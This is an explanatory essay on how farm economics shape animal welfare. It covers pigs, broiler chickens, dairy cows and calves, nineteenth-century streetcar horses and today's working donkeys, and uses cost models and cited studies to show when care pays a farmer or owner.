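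On commercial farms, more than one in ten live-born piglets often die before weaning. Danish breeders had selected for litter size since the early 1990s, and in 2004 they changed their target from the number of piglets born to the number alive five days after birth. A sow that produces many weak piglets does badly on the new target, but it still gives breeders no reason to care about deaths after day five or about the sow.

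Sow deaths in the United States rose during the 2010s, to more than one in ten a year in many large herds. Researchers have not established how much of the rise came from larger litters. But a farmer could profit from large litters even if they killed many sows. With two litters a year, the sow in the example weans 4.6 more piglets. Suppose each is worth $20 more than it cost to rear to that age, and a dead sow costs $600, including her replacement and the litter lost with her. The extra piglets then earn the farmer $92 per sow each year, and the annual death rate would have to rise by about 15 percentage points to cancel that gain.

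### Crowding on thin margins

A veterinarian interviewed by Lagoda and colleagues in 2024 gave the example of a farm that makes only $3 per pig. Spending one more dollar on each pig's comfort would take a third of that profit. Another interviewee found pain relief hard to justify because it brought no direct financial return. A manager called toys a waste of money because the sows ate them, although pigs make most use of toys they can destroy.

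Three of the four managers said that overstocking could increase production and profit. Eight of the ten people interviewed described ways it could reduce them, such as slower growth and pigs biting one another's tails. Crowding makes sick animals harder to reach, so staff may miss treatments or leave a suffering pig alive too long. A farmer sees the income from extra pigs at the next sale, while these problems build up more slowly and are harder to trace to the crowding.

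All ten people worked with farms that cut piglets' tails short to prevent biting. Like trimming hens' beaks, this is decoupling, because any boredom or crowding that sets off the biting remains. One person had seen no tail biting for five years, but the farm still docked tails. The docking may have been why, and the farm couldn't find out without leaving some tails intact.

A pig is worth more than a chicken, so a farmer has more reason to save a sick one. If a pig costs $150 to rear and the margin is $3 per pig, one death wipes out the profit on 50 others, and a farmer can easily justify ten minutes' work to prevent it. All ten people said their farms or clients used separate hospital pens for sick pigs, but they weren't asked whether this was for the pigs' sake or to limit losses.

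Beef calves are worth more still, but giving them more room can also lose money. Ahmed and colleagues modelled a typical Swedish farm with 20 cows and 20 calves and raised the indoor space for each calf from 2.2 to 2.7 square metres, which left room for only 16 calves. In the version where the calves stayed indoors, those 16 grew faster and together brought in about 1,350 kronor more after the cost of extra feed, but the farm lost 10,076 kronor by keeping four fewer. Its income after variable costs fell by 17.3%, within a range of 6.9 to 18.7% across all versions. The model left out any savings on disease and labour. In the indoor version, these would have to reach about 545 kronor for each remaining calf before the extra room paid for itself.

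### Rules that tie density to the animals' condition

A regulator can use the farmer's interest in crowding by allowing it only on farms where the animals are doing well. In Denmark, according to AL-Saeedi and colleagues, chicken farmers may keep 33 kg of birds per square metre, or 39 kg if they meet further environmental and legal standards. To reach 42 kg, they must also have good management, no recent violations of animal protection law and low mortality over seven flocks. In the shed budget, that last increase was worth €8,800 a year, so a farmer who let mortality rise could lose far more than the value of the dead birds.

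Mortality figures leave out lame birds that survive to slaughter. If culled birds count as deaths, a limit on mortality may discourage the farmer from killing a bird that is suffering. Sweden and Denmark therefore also have slaughterhouse inspectors score a sample of each flock for the foot sores that birds get from standing on wet litter. The authorities can make a farm with poor scores keep fewer birds. Any bird that reaches slaughter can be checked, and the farmer can't hide the sores by selling the birds quickly.

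These schemes work best for problems that a farmer can fix without slowing growth. Better ventilation and drier litter, for example, improve the birds' feet and protect the farmer's permission to fill the shed. But a flock can have excellent foot scores while many of its birds have painful legs, which inspectors could miss unless they also watched the birds walk. And since the reward for healthy feet is permission to keep more birds, each improvement in one part of their welfare may leave them with less space.

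### Retailers' chicken standards

Supermarkets and restaurant chains can require better conditions from the farms that supply them. Poultry World's *Poultry welfare comes at a cost* reports that over 300 companies have signed the European Chicken Commitment. Signatories promised to meet its requirements by 2026, according to Poultry World's *Economics of slow growing broilers*.

The Commitment requires fewer birds per square metre and a longer growing period, so a shed sells 37% fewer birds a year. The slower-growing breeds also yield less meat for their weight, so the shed's yearly meat output falls by 44%. At the old price of €1.20 per kilogram, the farmer would lose 45 cents on every bird. To earn the same yearly profit from the shed as before, he would need about €1.49 per kilogram.

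Gittins and colleagues estimate that production costs would rise by 37.5% per kilogram of meat. If the farm accounts for a quarter of the shop price, McInerney's rough estimate, chicken would cost shoppers about 9% more. Poultry World's *Transition to European Chicken Commitment has a major impact* reports a higher estimate of 54.2% from the German poultry association, which also counted the cost of hatcheries, feed mills and slaughterhouses running below capacity. Wageningen University & Research's *Impact of the European Chicken Commitment (ECC) broiler production system* found that costs would rise less in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland than in the Netherlands. According to Faunalytics' *The Impact Of The European Chicken Commitment*, the Wageningen team used 2024 as its base year and wanted to give a view independent of the industry's own research.

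Campaigners accept part of the industry's case. In *Mitigating economic and environmental impacts is critical to delivering better welfare* (2024), Compassion in Food Business says that the change typically raises costs and may increase environmental impact, but argues that farms can reduce both by adjusting their practices. The change would also require about 13% more birds to produce the same amount of meat, because each slower-growing bird provides about 11% less.

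The standards have spread furthest where retailers acted together. In 2021, Dutch supermarkets decided to switch all their fresh chicken to at least the one-star level of Beter Leven, a Dutch animal protection label, and to complete the switch during 2023, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Welfare, environmental impact and economy of broiler chicken production*. Their shoppers could then no longer buy cheaper fresh chicken from crowded sheds. In Denmark, slower-growing birds make up an estimated 29% of production.

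A retailer that acts alone risks losing customers to cheaper competitors, and a government that acts alone risks losing domestic sales to cheaper imports. Ingenbleek, Harvey and colleagues (2013), in *The European Market for Animal-Friendly Products in a Societal Context*, found that many of the experts they consulted looked to shops for improvement because international trade rules limited what governments could do about imports. A company can also sign a commitment before the sheds needed to fulfil it are built. Gittins and colleagues estimate that if all the farms in the European Union that now exceed 30 kg per square metre switched without new buildings, their meat output would fall by 41%.

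### Taxes, subsidies and a market in welfare

To correct the market failure he described, Cowen proposes taxing the sector that treats animals worse and subsidising the one that treats them better. This makes the better farm more profitable than the worse one, whereas a tax on all meat would reduce the number of animals without necessarily moving any to a better farm. Based on the figures for European chicken, the tax and subsidy together would have to cover a difference of about 76 cents per kilogram of meat, less whatever extra shoppers were willing to pay.

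*The Animal-Welfare Levy* (Espinosa and Treich, 2024) bases the tax on how the animals fare. Under total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the levy is a tax if the animal's life is not worth living and a subsidy if it is, because selling meat then brings a good life into existence. Under average utilitarianism, which looks at wellbeing per individual, the levy is a tax either way, as long as people fare better than animals. Even with cautious assumptions, the resulting taxes would make the most intensive farms unprofitable. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide whether a broiler's life is worth living before knowing whether to tax or subsidise it.

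Another proposal would let people pay for welfare without buying meat. Auditors would score each farm between 0 and 1 and multiply the score by the number of animals. A farm with 1,000 hens and a score of 0.44 would have 440 units to sell. Charities, companies and vegetarians could buy these units, and the price would show how much they valued better conditions. Buyers could refuse to credit practices they objected to, such as cages.

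Because the units depend on the number of animals, this market could reward crowding too. Suppose 100 birds in a shed score 0.9 each, and adding 50 more lowers the score to 0.7. The farm's units rise from 90 to 105, although every bird is worse off. The proposal tries to prevent this by giving a score of zero to the lowest conditions that buyers would pay for. If that minimum were at 0.5 on the old scale, the scores would become 0.8 and 0.4, and crowding would reduce the farm's units from 80 to 60. The birds' protection therefore depends on where buyers set the minimum and on enough of them paying. Each buyer may prefer to leave the paying to others, since everyone who cares about the birds benefits whoever pays.

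## Dairy cows: income that depends on a body that keeps producing

A farmer earns money from a dairy cow for years rather than weeks. She has her first calf at about two years old, gives milk for most of the following year and must become pregnant again for the cycle to continue. If she falls ill, the farmer may lose milk, wait longer for the next calf or have to replace her before her milk has covered the cost of rearing her. Income from a dairy cow should therefore follow her health more closely than income from a broiler follows its health. Whether this protects her depends on whether improving her wellbeing further would still increase her output.

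### What the farmer loses with a cow

Edwardes, van der Voort and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating the mechanics behind sub-optimal mobility and the associated economic losses*, modelled a Dutch herd of 125 cows. They treat a cow as equipment that loses value with use. The farmer pays to rear her, gets some of the money back from the slaughterhouse and spreads the difference over six lactations, the periods of milking that follow each calving. If she leaves early, the loss is

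(rearing cost − slaughter value) / 6 × number of lactations she did not complete.

The model's most likely rearing cost is €1,790. A 600 kg cow whose carcass makes up 60% of her weight would fetch €878 at €2.44 per kilogram. Spread over six lactations, the €912 difference is €152 per lactation, so a farmer who culls her after two writes off €608. The chicken farmer lost at most €2.89 on a bird. At the model's wage of €30.70 an hour, 20 minutes spent on a cow's foot costs about €10, which is easy to justify if it keeps her in the herd.

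### The cost of one lame cow

Edwardes and colleagues simulated eight hoof disorders and scored each cow's walking from 1 (normal) to 5 (severely lame). They then compared the herd's finances with those of the same herd without hoof disorders. Dividing the yearly losses by the number of cases gives the direct cost of one case:

| Item | Moderate case (worst score 3) | Severe case (worst score 4) |
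|---|---|---|
| Lost milk | €58 | €111 |
| Culling because of lameness | €10 | €85 |
| Milk discarded after antibiotics | €5 | €11 |
| Veterinarian | €0 | €12 |
| Farmer's labour | €0 | €15 |
| Treatments | €0 | €9 |
| Feed saved | −€4 | −€8 |
| Total (rounded) | €70 | €236 |

The herd has about 44 moderate and 18 severe cases a year. In the model, moderate cases involve no labour because the farmer leaves them for the hoof trimmer, who visits twice a year.

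Lameness also causes losses that the model can't assign to a single case. Lame cows conceive later, so the farmer culls more of them for infertility, and the young cows that replace them give less milk. These effects cost the farmer another €6,281 a year on average, but the simulations ranged from a gain of €6,174 to a loss of €19,499. Together, the direct and indirect losses come to €15,342 a year, or about €122 for every cow in the herd, lame or not.

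*Cost of lameness in dairy herds* (2023) puts the cost at €12.10 per week of lameness. At that rate, a moderate case in the Dutch model, which typically lasts 134 days, would cost €232 instead of €70. The gap is partly because the 2023 model doesn't separate moderate from severe cases and measures the effect on the whole farm's gross margin. For the United Kingdom, *Estimating the burden of multiple endemic diseases and health conditions* estimates a yearly loss of £113 per cow in the herd. That estimate corrects for cows that have several diseases at once. Adding up the published costs for each disease would have made the total for all diseases 61% higher.

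In the 2023 model, each additional lame cow costs as much as the average one, so a farmer who has already cured half the herd would gain as much from curing the next cow as from curing the first. This suggests that income keeps rising with hoof health even where lameness is fairly rare, although the remaining cases may be harder to prevent.

How much a farmer loses to lameness depends heavily on what a new cow costs. When Edwardes and colleagues raised the cost of rearing a replacement by 20%, the herd's yearly loss from lameness rose to €22,354, and when they lowered it by 20%, the loss fell to €8,379. A higher slaughter price reduced the loss, because the farmer recovered more from each lame cow sent away. As with the hens in Lusk and Norwood's barn, the farmer has more reason to protect an animal that is expensive to replace.

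Lost milk is also an uneven guide to which feet need attention, because it varies by lesion and doesn't measure how much the foot hurts. *Lesion-specific impacts of lameness on milk yield and composition* estimates that a cow loses 6.57 kg of milk a day with digital dermatitis, an infection of the skin around the hoof, and 2.98 kg with a sole ulcer. It puts the loss at 1.29 kg with white line disease, in which the sole separates from the hoof wall. At the Dutch model's milk price of 35 cents per kg, these losses come to €2.30, €1.04 and €0.45 a day.

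### The cost of an udder infection

Mastitis is an inflammation of the udder, usually caused by bacteria. In clinical mastitis the farmer can see clots in the milk or a swollen udder. In subclinical mastitis the only sign is a higher somatic cell count, which mostly measures the white blood cells that enter the udder to fight infection.

Álvarez, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Economic impact of clinical and subclinical mastitis*, combined the 2023 records of 63 Spanish farms with published estimates of how the disease affects cows. A clinical case cost €920 on average. Over a year, clinical cases cost the average farm €13,163:

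- €3,680 in lost milk
- €3,034 in early culling
- €2,251 in milk that the farmer had to throw away
- €1,757 in labour
- €740 in diagnosis and €614 in treatment
- about €823 in delayed pregnancies
- €265 in deaths.

Subclinical mastitis cost the average farm more, €18,481, although nobody could see it. Álvarez and colleagues assumed that a cow loses half a kilogram of milk a day each time her cell count doubles from 50,000 per millilitre. If S is her cell count, the daily loss in kilograms is

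0.5 × log₂(S / 50,000).

At 400,000 cells, the count has doubled three times, so the cow gives 1.5 kg less milk a day. At the Spanish farms' average price of 51 cents per kilogram, this costs the farmer 77 cents a day.

Both totals are sensitive to the assumptions taken from other research. When Álvarez and colleagues varied these within their published ranges, early culling became the largest cost in 72% of simulations, ahead of lost milk. The farms had also joined a milk-quality programme with at least one veterinary visit a month, so they may not be typical. But a farmer who tests the milk has a financial reason to act on an infection before the cow looks ill. There is no such test for lameness, so the farmer has to notice it by eye.

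### Why so many cows stay lame

Jensen, Oehm and colleagues (2022) visited 765 farms in three regions for *German Farmers' Awareness of Lameness in Their Dairy Herds*. They asked farmers how many of their cows were lame or did not walk soundly, and veterinarians scored the herd on the same day. They counted a cow as lame if she scored 3 or worse, or showed at least two signs of lameness while tied in a stall.

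| Median farm | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows lame according to the veterinarians | 23.1% | 39.1% | 23.2% |
| Cows lame according to the farmer | 9.5% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Farmer's figure as a share of the veterinarians' | 42.9% | 24.0% | 30.0% |

Even these shares may overstate how well the farmers recognised lameness, because the study compared totals rather than individual cows. A farmer who said ten cows were lame might have had the wrong cows in mind. Fifty-eight farmers thought they had no lame cows. Twenty were right, but on 12 of the other farms at least a quarter of the herd was lame.

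Only 6 to 9% of the farmers invited took part, and the veterinarians agreed only moderately when they scored the same cows. But random scoring errors would not make farmers' estimates so consistently low. Some farmers may call a cow "lame" only when it can barely walk. In the east and south, farmers' estimates agreed better with the number of severely lame cows.

Farmers who agreed that seeing a cow in pain affected them recognised a smaller share of the lameness in their herds than those who disagreed or were undecided. Farmers who were fully satisfied with their herd's health also recognised a smaller share of the lameness.

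Once a farmer knows that a cow is lame, treating her usually pays. In the Dutch model, a moderate case costs about 50 cents a day. If €10 worth of labour halved its length, the farmer would save €35, a net gain of €25 before materials. The gain is less certain once the farmer also counts the time spent finding lame cows. Watching the herd walk for half an hour a week would cost about €800 a year. Catching all 44 moderate cases would bring in about €1,100, but catching 60% of them would bring in only €660.

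Automatic sensors could replace some of this watching. Edwardes, van der Voort and Hogeveen, in *The economics of sensor-based management of dairy cow suboptimal mobility*, simulated 80 combinations of sensor quality and ways of using the alerts. The sensors made money in 39 of them, at most €51 per cow a year. They made more when the farmer ranked the alerts by priority, so that staff did not have to check every flagged cow.

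A farmer's skill at spotting lame cows also affects which trimming schedule is cheapest. Waldbauer, Spackman and colleagues (2024), in *Partial herd hoof trimming results in a higher economic net benefit*, modelled sole ulcers in a Canadian herd of 100 cows. Under one schedule, every cow is trimmed twice a year. Under the other, about 18 cows are trimmed every two months, and a cow with an ulcer has a 54% chance of being among them because the farmer may notice how she walks. Trimming part of the herd saved $4,337 over three years. If the farmer chose the cows at random, trimming the whole herd was the better investment. According to *Cost of lameness in dairy herds*, preventive trimming reduced lameness more than time spent on early detection did, so a farmer who is poor at spotting lame cows can still reduce lameness a good deal by trimming on schedule.

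### Floors and pasture

A farmer can also prevent lameness by changing where the cows stand, but the return takes longer. A sole ulcer may appear four to six weeks or more after the damage inside the hoof, so it is hard to connect with a particular floor. In the 2023 model, the choice between concrete and textured flooring strongly affected how many cows had sole ulcers and white line disease. The lame share of the herd ranged from 26 to 98%, depending on the floor and the other management choices.

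If a better floor removed a third of the losses in the Dutch model, it would save about €41 per cow a year. Over ten years, those savings would be worth about €315 today if the farmer could earn 5% a year on the money elsewhere. A floor that cost €500 per cow would therefore lose money. A farmer who expected to retire in five years would have even less reason to install it.

Pasture gives cows a softer surface, and the Dutch model assumes 58 new cases of poor walking per 100 cows in the grazing season, compared with 66 in the housing season. Lameness is still expensive for herds that graze. *Suboptimal mobility in spring calving, pasture-based dairy* estimates that a herd with very poor mobility earns €16,500 less than one with good mobility. Grazing also requires enough land within walking distance of the milking parlour, and a cow's diet is harder to control in a field than in a barn.

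A cow may also value being able to go outside even when it doesn't make her feet healthier. Some of the Scottish farmers interviewed in *What Are the Positives* had milking robots and let their cows choose between barn and field at any hour. On other farms, the cows' choice depended on the weather, the land and the layout of the buildings. Lameness reduces a cow's milk yield, but a healthy cow who would rather be outside may give just as much milk indoors, so the farmer may have no financial reason to let her out.

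### Do farms with better welfare earn more?

van Eerdenburg, Di Giacinto and colleagues (2021), in *A New, Practical Animal Welfare Assessment for Dairy Farmers*, scored 60 Dutch farms on feed and water, housing, health and behaviour. They visited the farms repeatedly over two years and advised the farmers on improvements. At the end, they compared the scores with each farm's annual milk return, a measure of the yearly income from each cow's milk based on the kilograms of fat and protein in it.

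Farms in the "enhanced" welfare category had a milk return €190 per cow higher than farms in the "acceptable" category below it. Better health scores were also associated with higher returns. The total welfare score, which adds the four parts together, had no statistically significant relationship with milk return (p = 0.12), but a study of this size could miss a modest one.

The milk return, like the sales figure from the mountain dairy farms, leaves out what the farmer spent. Skilled farmers may also have both healthier cows and richer milk, without one causing the other. The correlation therefore doesn't justify the study's conclusion that investing in welfare will lead to better economic results.

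The changes in the scores also don't fit that conclusion well. Between April 2013 and April 2015, the average score for feed and water rose from 37 to 64, for housing from 53 to 60 and for behaviour from 26 to 40. The health score, the only part with a significant link to milk returns, went from 43 to 42. The farmers improved their cows' lives, but the study found no evidence that most of these improvements brought a financial return.

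### Breeding for milk

For much of the twentieth century, breeders selected dairy cows mainly for yield. A high-yielding cow often can't eat enough in the weeks after calving to supply the energy in her milk, so she draws on her body fat. This can delay her return to fertility and weaken her resistance to disease.

Genes that raise yield therefore also tend to raise the risk of illness. Geneticists measure this link with a genetic correlation, written *r*, which is 0 if the two traits are unrelated and 1 if they always rise together. For milk yield and mastitis, it is often around 0.3. If breeders select only for milk and raise yield by one genetic standard deviation, the tendency to mastitis rises by about 0.3 standard deviations.

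Breeders can counteract this with an index that puts a price on both traits. Let M be an animal's genetic value for milk and D its genetic tendency to disease, each measured in standard deviations. If *m* is the value of one standard deviation of milk and *d* the cost of one of disease, breeders choose the animals with the highest

I = *m*M − *d*D.

If breeders knew M and D exactly, disease would change in each generation in proportion to *rm* − *d*, so it would fall only if *d* were greater than *rm*. With a correlation of 0.3 and milk worth €100 per standard deviation, disease must cost more than €30 per standard deviation before the herd becomes healthier. At €20, selecting on the index is still more profitable than selecting for milk alone, and it slows the rise in disease but doesn't stop it. Breeders can therefore weight disease by exactly what it costs the farmer and still lower the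 cows' wellbeing.

This makes the choice of price important. *Application of a Bio-Economic Model to Demonstrate the Importance of Health Traits* calculated prices for three Lithuanian breeds. Reducing mastitis by one percentage point was worth €1.64 to €1.82 per cow a year, about as much as 8 to 11 kg of extra milk. That is €164 to €182 per case, far below the Spanish figure of €920. *Udder, Claw, and Reproductive Health in Genomic Selection of the Czech Holstein* valued foot disorders at little more than a third of the cost in a recent study of lameness, mainly because that study also counted lost milk and the greater risk of infertility and culling. Leaving out lost milk can be correct, since an index that already rewards milk would otherwise count it twice. But if breeders also leave out early culling, they set the price of disease too low.

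The Nordic countries began breeding dairy cows for health earlier than most. Norway included mastitis in its breeding goal in the 1970s, and Denmark, Finland and Sweden now share an index, Nordic Total Merit, that covers fertility, udder health and hoof health as well as milk. They could do this because veterinarians reported treatments to central databases. Whether a cow gets mastitis depends mostly on her surroundings, so breeders can learn little about her genes from her record alone, but they can learn a good deal about a bull's genes from the records of his many daughters.

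Norwegian Red cows have become genetically more resistant to mastitis since about 1990, while their yield has also increased. The genetic fertility of American Holsteins declined for decades, then stopped declining after breeders began to select for productive life and, from 2003, for the rate at which a bull's daughters became pregnant. Geneticists estimate these changes separately from farm conditions, so better management can't explain them.

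This kind of breeding spares the cow the illness, but it can also decouple the farmer's income from the cow's wellbeing. If her hooves stay healthy on concrete, the farmer no longer loses milk because of the hard floor, but the cow still has nothing softer to walk on.

### Penalties for high cell counts

Dairies test milk for somatic cells because milk with a high count is of lower quality and yields less cheese. In the European Union, raw cow's milk may contain at most 400,000 cells per millilitre, averaged over three months. Many dairies also pay a bonus for low counts or deduct money for high ones.

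The adjustment applies to all the milk in the tank, so a small one can affect a farm's income more than the disease itself. The average Spanish farm sold about 1.49 million kilograms a year, so a deduction of one cent per kilogram would cost it €14,900, more than it lost to all its clinical mastitis. A farm just over the threshold therefore gains a lot from curing a few cows, while a farm well below it gains nothing extra from the dairy.

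A farmer can avoid the penalty without curing any cows. If 99 cows have 150,000 cells per millilitre of milk, one has five million, and all give the same amount of milk, the tank will contain 198,500 cells per millilitre. The farmer could bring that down to 150,000 by treating the infected cow, throwing away her milk or sending her to slaughter. Which of these is cheapest depends on her age, her yield and the price of a replacement.

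Dairies can't do the same for lameness by testing the tank, because milk from a lame cow is as good as any other. To reward farmers for sound feet, a dairy would have to send someone to watch the cows walk. Without such a reward, a lame cow's pain affects the farmer's income only through how much milk she gives and how long she stays in the herd.

### Calves on the same farm

A cow has to calve to give milk, and about half of her calves are male. A female calf may join the herd and earn money for years. A male can't give milk and puts on less muscle than a calf from a beef breed, so farmers usually sell him within a few weeks. Some farmers kill him at birth if his sale price wouldn't cover the cost of the milk he drinks and the labour of raising him. Because the same people look after both calves on the same farm, comparing their treatment is a useful test of how payoff affects care.

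Calves are born with almost no antibodies and have to get them from colostrum, the cow's first milk, within hours of birth. Surveys of Canadian dairy farmers have found that most give colostrum to male calves, but that a minority don't always do so or take less care over it than they do for females. Most farmers, then, do more for a male than his price alone would explain, whether out of habit, out of concern or because treating all calves alike is simpler. The surveys rely on farmers' own answers, and farmers may prefer not to admit neglect.

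The difference in price can determine whether extra care is profitable. Suppose 15 more minutes with a newborn calf cost €7.70 and lower its risk of dying before sale by five percentage points. If the calf is worth €50, the lower risk is worth €2.50 on average, so the farmer loses money on the extra care. If the calf is worth €400, the lower risk is worth €20, which more than covers the cost.

Many farmers have recently moved from the first situation towards the second. They use sexed semen, which produces mostly females, to breed replacements from their best cows, and semen from beef bulls for the rest. The crossbred calves grow more muscle and sell for much more than purebred dairy calves. In the United States, some sold for around $1,000 within days of birth in 2025. The higher price gives farmers a reason to keep these calves alive until they leave the farm. It may also lead farmers to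 choose bulls that sire bigger calves, which are harder for the cow to deliver.

A high price alone doesn't show that calves are getting better care. To find out, researchers would have to compare antibody levels, illness and deaths among female dairy, male dairy and beef-cross calves on the same farms, before and after prices rose. Much of the benefit of colostrum comes after the sale, when the calf is on a lorry or in a rearing barn with calves from other farms. If it falls ill there, the buyer bears the loss. The dairy farmer has a financial reason to prevent that illness only if buyers pay more for calves with enough antibodies, or stop buying from farms whose calves get sick.

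## Working animals: who bears the loss when the animal breaks down

The owner of a working animal can pass a loss on to the buyer by selling the animal once its legs begin to fail, as a dairy farmer can by selling a calf. A hired driver may bear none of the loss.

Keeping an animal for work does not necessarily protect it better than keeping it for meat. Pain and exhaustion directly reduce the work it can do, but the owner decides how hard it works and may gain by using it up and buying another. Whether the owner gains depends on the *replacement cost*, what the owner must spend to put another animal in its place.

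### How long a streetcar horse lasted

American cities relied on horses in the nineteenth century. Manhattan still had 130,000 in 1900 and Chicago 74,000, according to The Henry Ford's *Horse-Drawn Vehicles in the City*. The *Review of The Horse in the City* (2009), about a history by Clay McShane and Joel Tarr, describes the horse as a "living machine" that moved goods and passengers.

Street railway companies kept hundreds or thousands of horses to pull passenger cars along rails, and they tracked what the animals cost. In 1885 the Street Railway Journal printed a debate among railway managers about how far a horse should travel each day. A horse then cost $150 to $160.

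| Company | Miles per horse per day | Horses replaced or lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal | 14 | 12.5% |
| Chicago | 14–16 | 20–25% |
| The association president's company | 16–17 | 22.5% |
| Philadelphia | 19–21 | 25–30% |

Montreal's horses lasted eight years and Philadelphia's four. Longer distances seem to have worn horses out sooner, but the cities also differed in other ways, and the Montreal company credited its climate. A Baltimore manager who ran both a city line and a suburban one thought five years' work in crowded streets equaled seven or eight in the suburbs, because of the frequent stops and starts. In Cincinnati, teams covered roughly 16 miles a day on some lines and nearly 19 on others, but the manager saw no difference in how long the horses lasted.

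Care seems to have mattered too. Calvin Richards, who ran a Boston company with 3,600 horses, told the other managers to use a horse as they would use themselves. In hot weather he put out tubs of thin oatmeal porridge along the route. He spent about $50,000 a year on new horses. If that was the full purchase price, it was enough to replace only about 9% of the company's horses each year.

### When it pays to wear a horse out

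Let K be the yearly cost of keeping a horse, D the value it loses between purchase and disposal, L its working life in years and *m* the miles it covers each day. Each mile then costs the company

(K + D/L) / 365*m*.

Working the horse harder increases *m* but shortens L.

*Running London's tramway* (2016) reprints accounts from 1886 that show what horses cost the North Metropolitan company, which had 2,681 of them. In six months 57 died and the company discarded 111, which implies a working life of about eight years. A horse cost about £38. The company got £6 for a discarded horse and less than £2 for a carcass, so it lost an average of £33 on each horse that died or was discarded. Feed and shoes came to about £24 per horse a year.

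Replacing horses therefore cost only about £4 per horse a year, out of a total of £28. If the company had worked its horses so hard that they lasted four years instead of eight, the total would have risen by about 15%, to £32. The heavier schedule would still have saved money if it raised each horse's mileage by more than 15%, for example from 14 miles a day to just over 16.

Horses in Philadelphia travelled 20 miles a day, 43% more than the 14 miles travelled by horses in Montreal. At London prices, and if every horse worked every day, the Philadelphia schedule would have cut the cost per mile by about 20% compared with Montreal's. But horses that work harder also eat more, and a one-third rise in the cost of their keep would have eliminated the saving.

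The Philadelphia manager also explained that his 20 miles counted only the horses at work. Over the whole stable, including horses that were resting or lame, the average was 14 or 15 miles. If Montreal's figure was also a whole-stable average, Philadelphia gained almost no extra work by wearing its horses out, and its schedule was the more expensive one. It is unclear from the debate which kind of average Montreal used.

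An expensive horse has more protection. If a horse lost £200 in value over its working life, halving that life would raise its yearly cost by about 50%, and the company would need 50% more miles from the horse to justify the shorter working life.

These figures make rest harder to justify. The association's secretary believed that one day off in seven would lengthen a horse's life enough to bring the company a gain of about 15%, even after counting the lost days. If this meant 15% more work over the horse's lifetime, a London horse would last almost 11 years instead of eight. But it would still eat on its day off, and the company would need a sixth more horses to run the same cars, so each mile would cost about 12% more. One New York manager nevertheless tried to give his horses the day off, and kept spare horses to do so.

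### Where the worn-out horses went

A horse could live for years after it became too slow for the cars. A writer in Commercial Motor, a trade paper, estimated in 1912 that a horse could do a full day's work until it was 12 to 14 years old and usually lived to between 15 and 20.

Newberry Frost bought horses for a Brooklyn street railway that had about 1,600 of them. In *Life of a Car Horse*, a newspaper interview, he said the horses' feet usually gave out first. The company then sold the horse to a dealer, who sold it to a farmer or peddler. The horse could still work at a walk, even if it couldn't keep up six miles an hour. An 1887 article in the Street Railway Journal describes a worse ending, in which a skinner bought the horse for its hide and fat.

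In the London accounts, the company lost £36 on a horse that died and £32 on one that it sold, so it saved £4 by selling a failing horse before it died. The buyer had paid only about £6, so replacing the horse cost him little compared with feeding it. He therefore had less reason to spare it than the company did, although its feet were now worse. But a peddler with a single horse earned nothing on the days it couldn't walk, whereas a company could send out another.

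The companies did gain from some kinds of care. Frost said that better feeding and attention had lengthened a horse's working life from four years to five. At $150 a horse, this saved $7.50 per horse a year, or $12,000 across the stable.

The driver had less to lose than the company. If he didn't hold the reins tightly when the car started, the horse strained itself. Repeated strains soon made it worthless for the railway, and the company bore the loss. Frost's company could dismiss a driver for cruelty, but only if somebody caught him. An 1885 editorial in the Street Railway Journal complained that many drivers believed car horses were made for blows. Passengers who asked for an extra stop didn't pay for the extra strain either.

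Even when the company bore the loss, it might look for an alternative to horses. In the hottest weather of June and July 1887, about 40 horses a day died in New York City. One company, the Belt Line, had put mostly inexperienced horses on a hard route after its barns burned down. By August it had probably lost about $10,000 worth of horses, and it was seriously considering electricity.

### Working horses and donkeys today

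People in many poorer countries still use horses, donkeys and mules to carry passengers, goods, water and waste. The animals' owners often depend on one animal or a few, which makes them more like the peddler than the street railway.

In surveys, many working equids are thin and injured. Assessors usually score body condition from 1 (very thin) to 5 (obese), and *Welfare Assessment and Identification of the Associated Risk Factors*, a study of donkeys in Egyptian brick kilns, treats 3 as good. *Equipment-related wounds and associated risk factors in working equids* reports an average score of 2 among 369 animals in Oromia, Ethiopia. They worked a median of ten hours a day, six days a week. Of these animals, 75.9% had wounds, and 72.6% had wounds from equipment such as girths and breast collars.

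*The Role and Welfare of Cart Donkeys Used in Waste Management* reports that 82.3% of 204 donkeys pulling waste carts in Karachi scored only 1.5 or 2. It cites an earlier study in Afghanistan, Egypt, India, Jordan and Pakistan, in which 70% of working animals scored 2 or less. *Analysis of the benefits and production challenges of working donkeys* cites a lameness rate of 27% among donkeys in Ethiopia.

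Harness sores are at least partly preventable. Earlier in the street railway debate, also printed in the Street Railway Journal, a Montreal manager claimed that none of his company's 460 horses had a sore neck or foot. He had an interest in saying so, but he also described a routine that would help. In summer, stablemen washed the horses' legs and bathed their shoulders when they came in. In Oromia, about 5% of drivers never took the harness off during breaks.

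Owners may neglect a wound partly because a wounded donkey can often still pull a cart. As with the dairy cow's sore foot, lost output is a poor measure of pain. The Kenyan owners surveyed for *Analysis of the benefits and production challenges of working donkeys* judged diseases by how much they reduced a donkey's work or how often they were fatal, which could explain why they didn't rank wounds among the important health problems.

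Other injuries come from conflicts with neighbours. In *Working donkey welfare assessment and owner survey in Meru County, Kenya*, Mellish and Stull (2025) examined 102 donkeys. They identified hobbling (tying an animal's legs together so it can't wander off) as a problem in 79% and found mutilation wounds in 48%. Elsewhere in Kenya, people sometimes cut donkeys that strayed onto their farms and damaged crops or property, and some of the donkeys died. Hobbling protects the donkey from such attacks and the owner from losing it, but the rope can also injure the donkey.

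### When the owner can't afford to care

*Welfare assessment of horses and mules used in recreational and muleteer work* (Romero, Meneses and Sanchez, 2022) names owners' limited money or knowledge as threats to working animals in developing countries. A poor owner may be unable to afford an improvement even if it would be profitable.

Suppose a donkey earns its owner $3 a day after feed and has a harness wound that needs six days' rest. Resting it costs $18 in lost earnings. If rest lowers the chance of losing a $150 donkey by 15 percentage points, it saves $22.50 on average, more than it costs. But an owner with no savings may need that $18 to feed a family. If he borrows it at 10% a month and repays it after three months, he owes about $24, and resting the donkey no longer pays. A richer owner who doesn't need to borrow would still gain by resting the same animal.

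Outside help can therefore improve an animal's condition without making it more valuable to its owner. *Assessment of community-based intervention approaches to improve the health and welfare* compares donkeys in parts of southern Ethiopia with and without community programmes. Wounds and lameness were significantly more common in the areas without a programme, and some donkeys there were severely lame. Eye discharge affected 11% of donkeys in those areas and 5.5% in areas with a programme. Differences in coughing and colic were not statistically significant.

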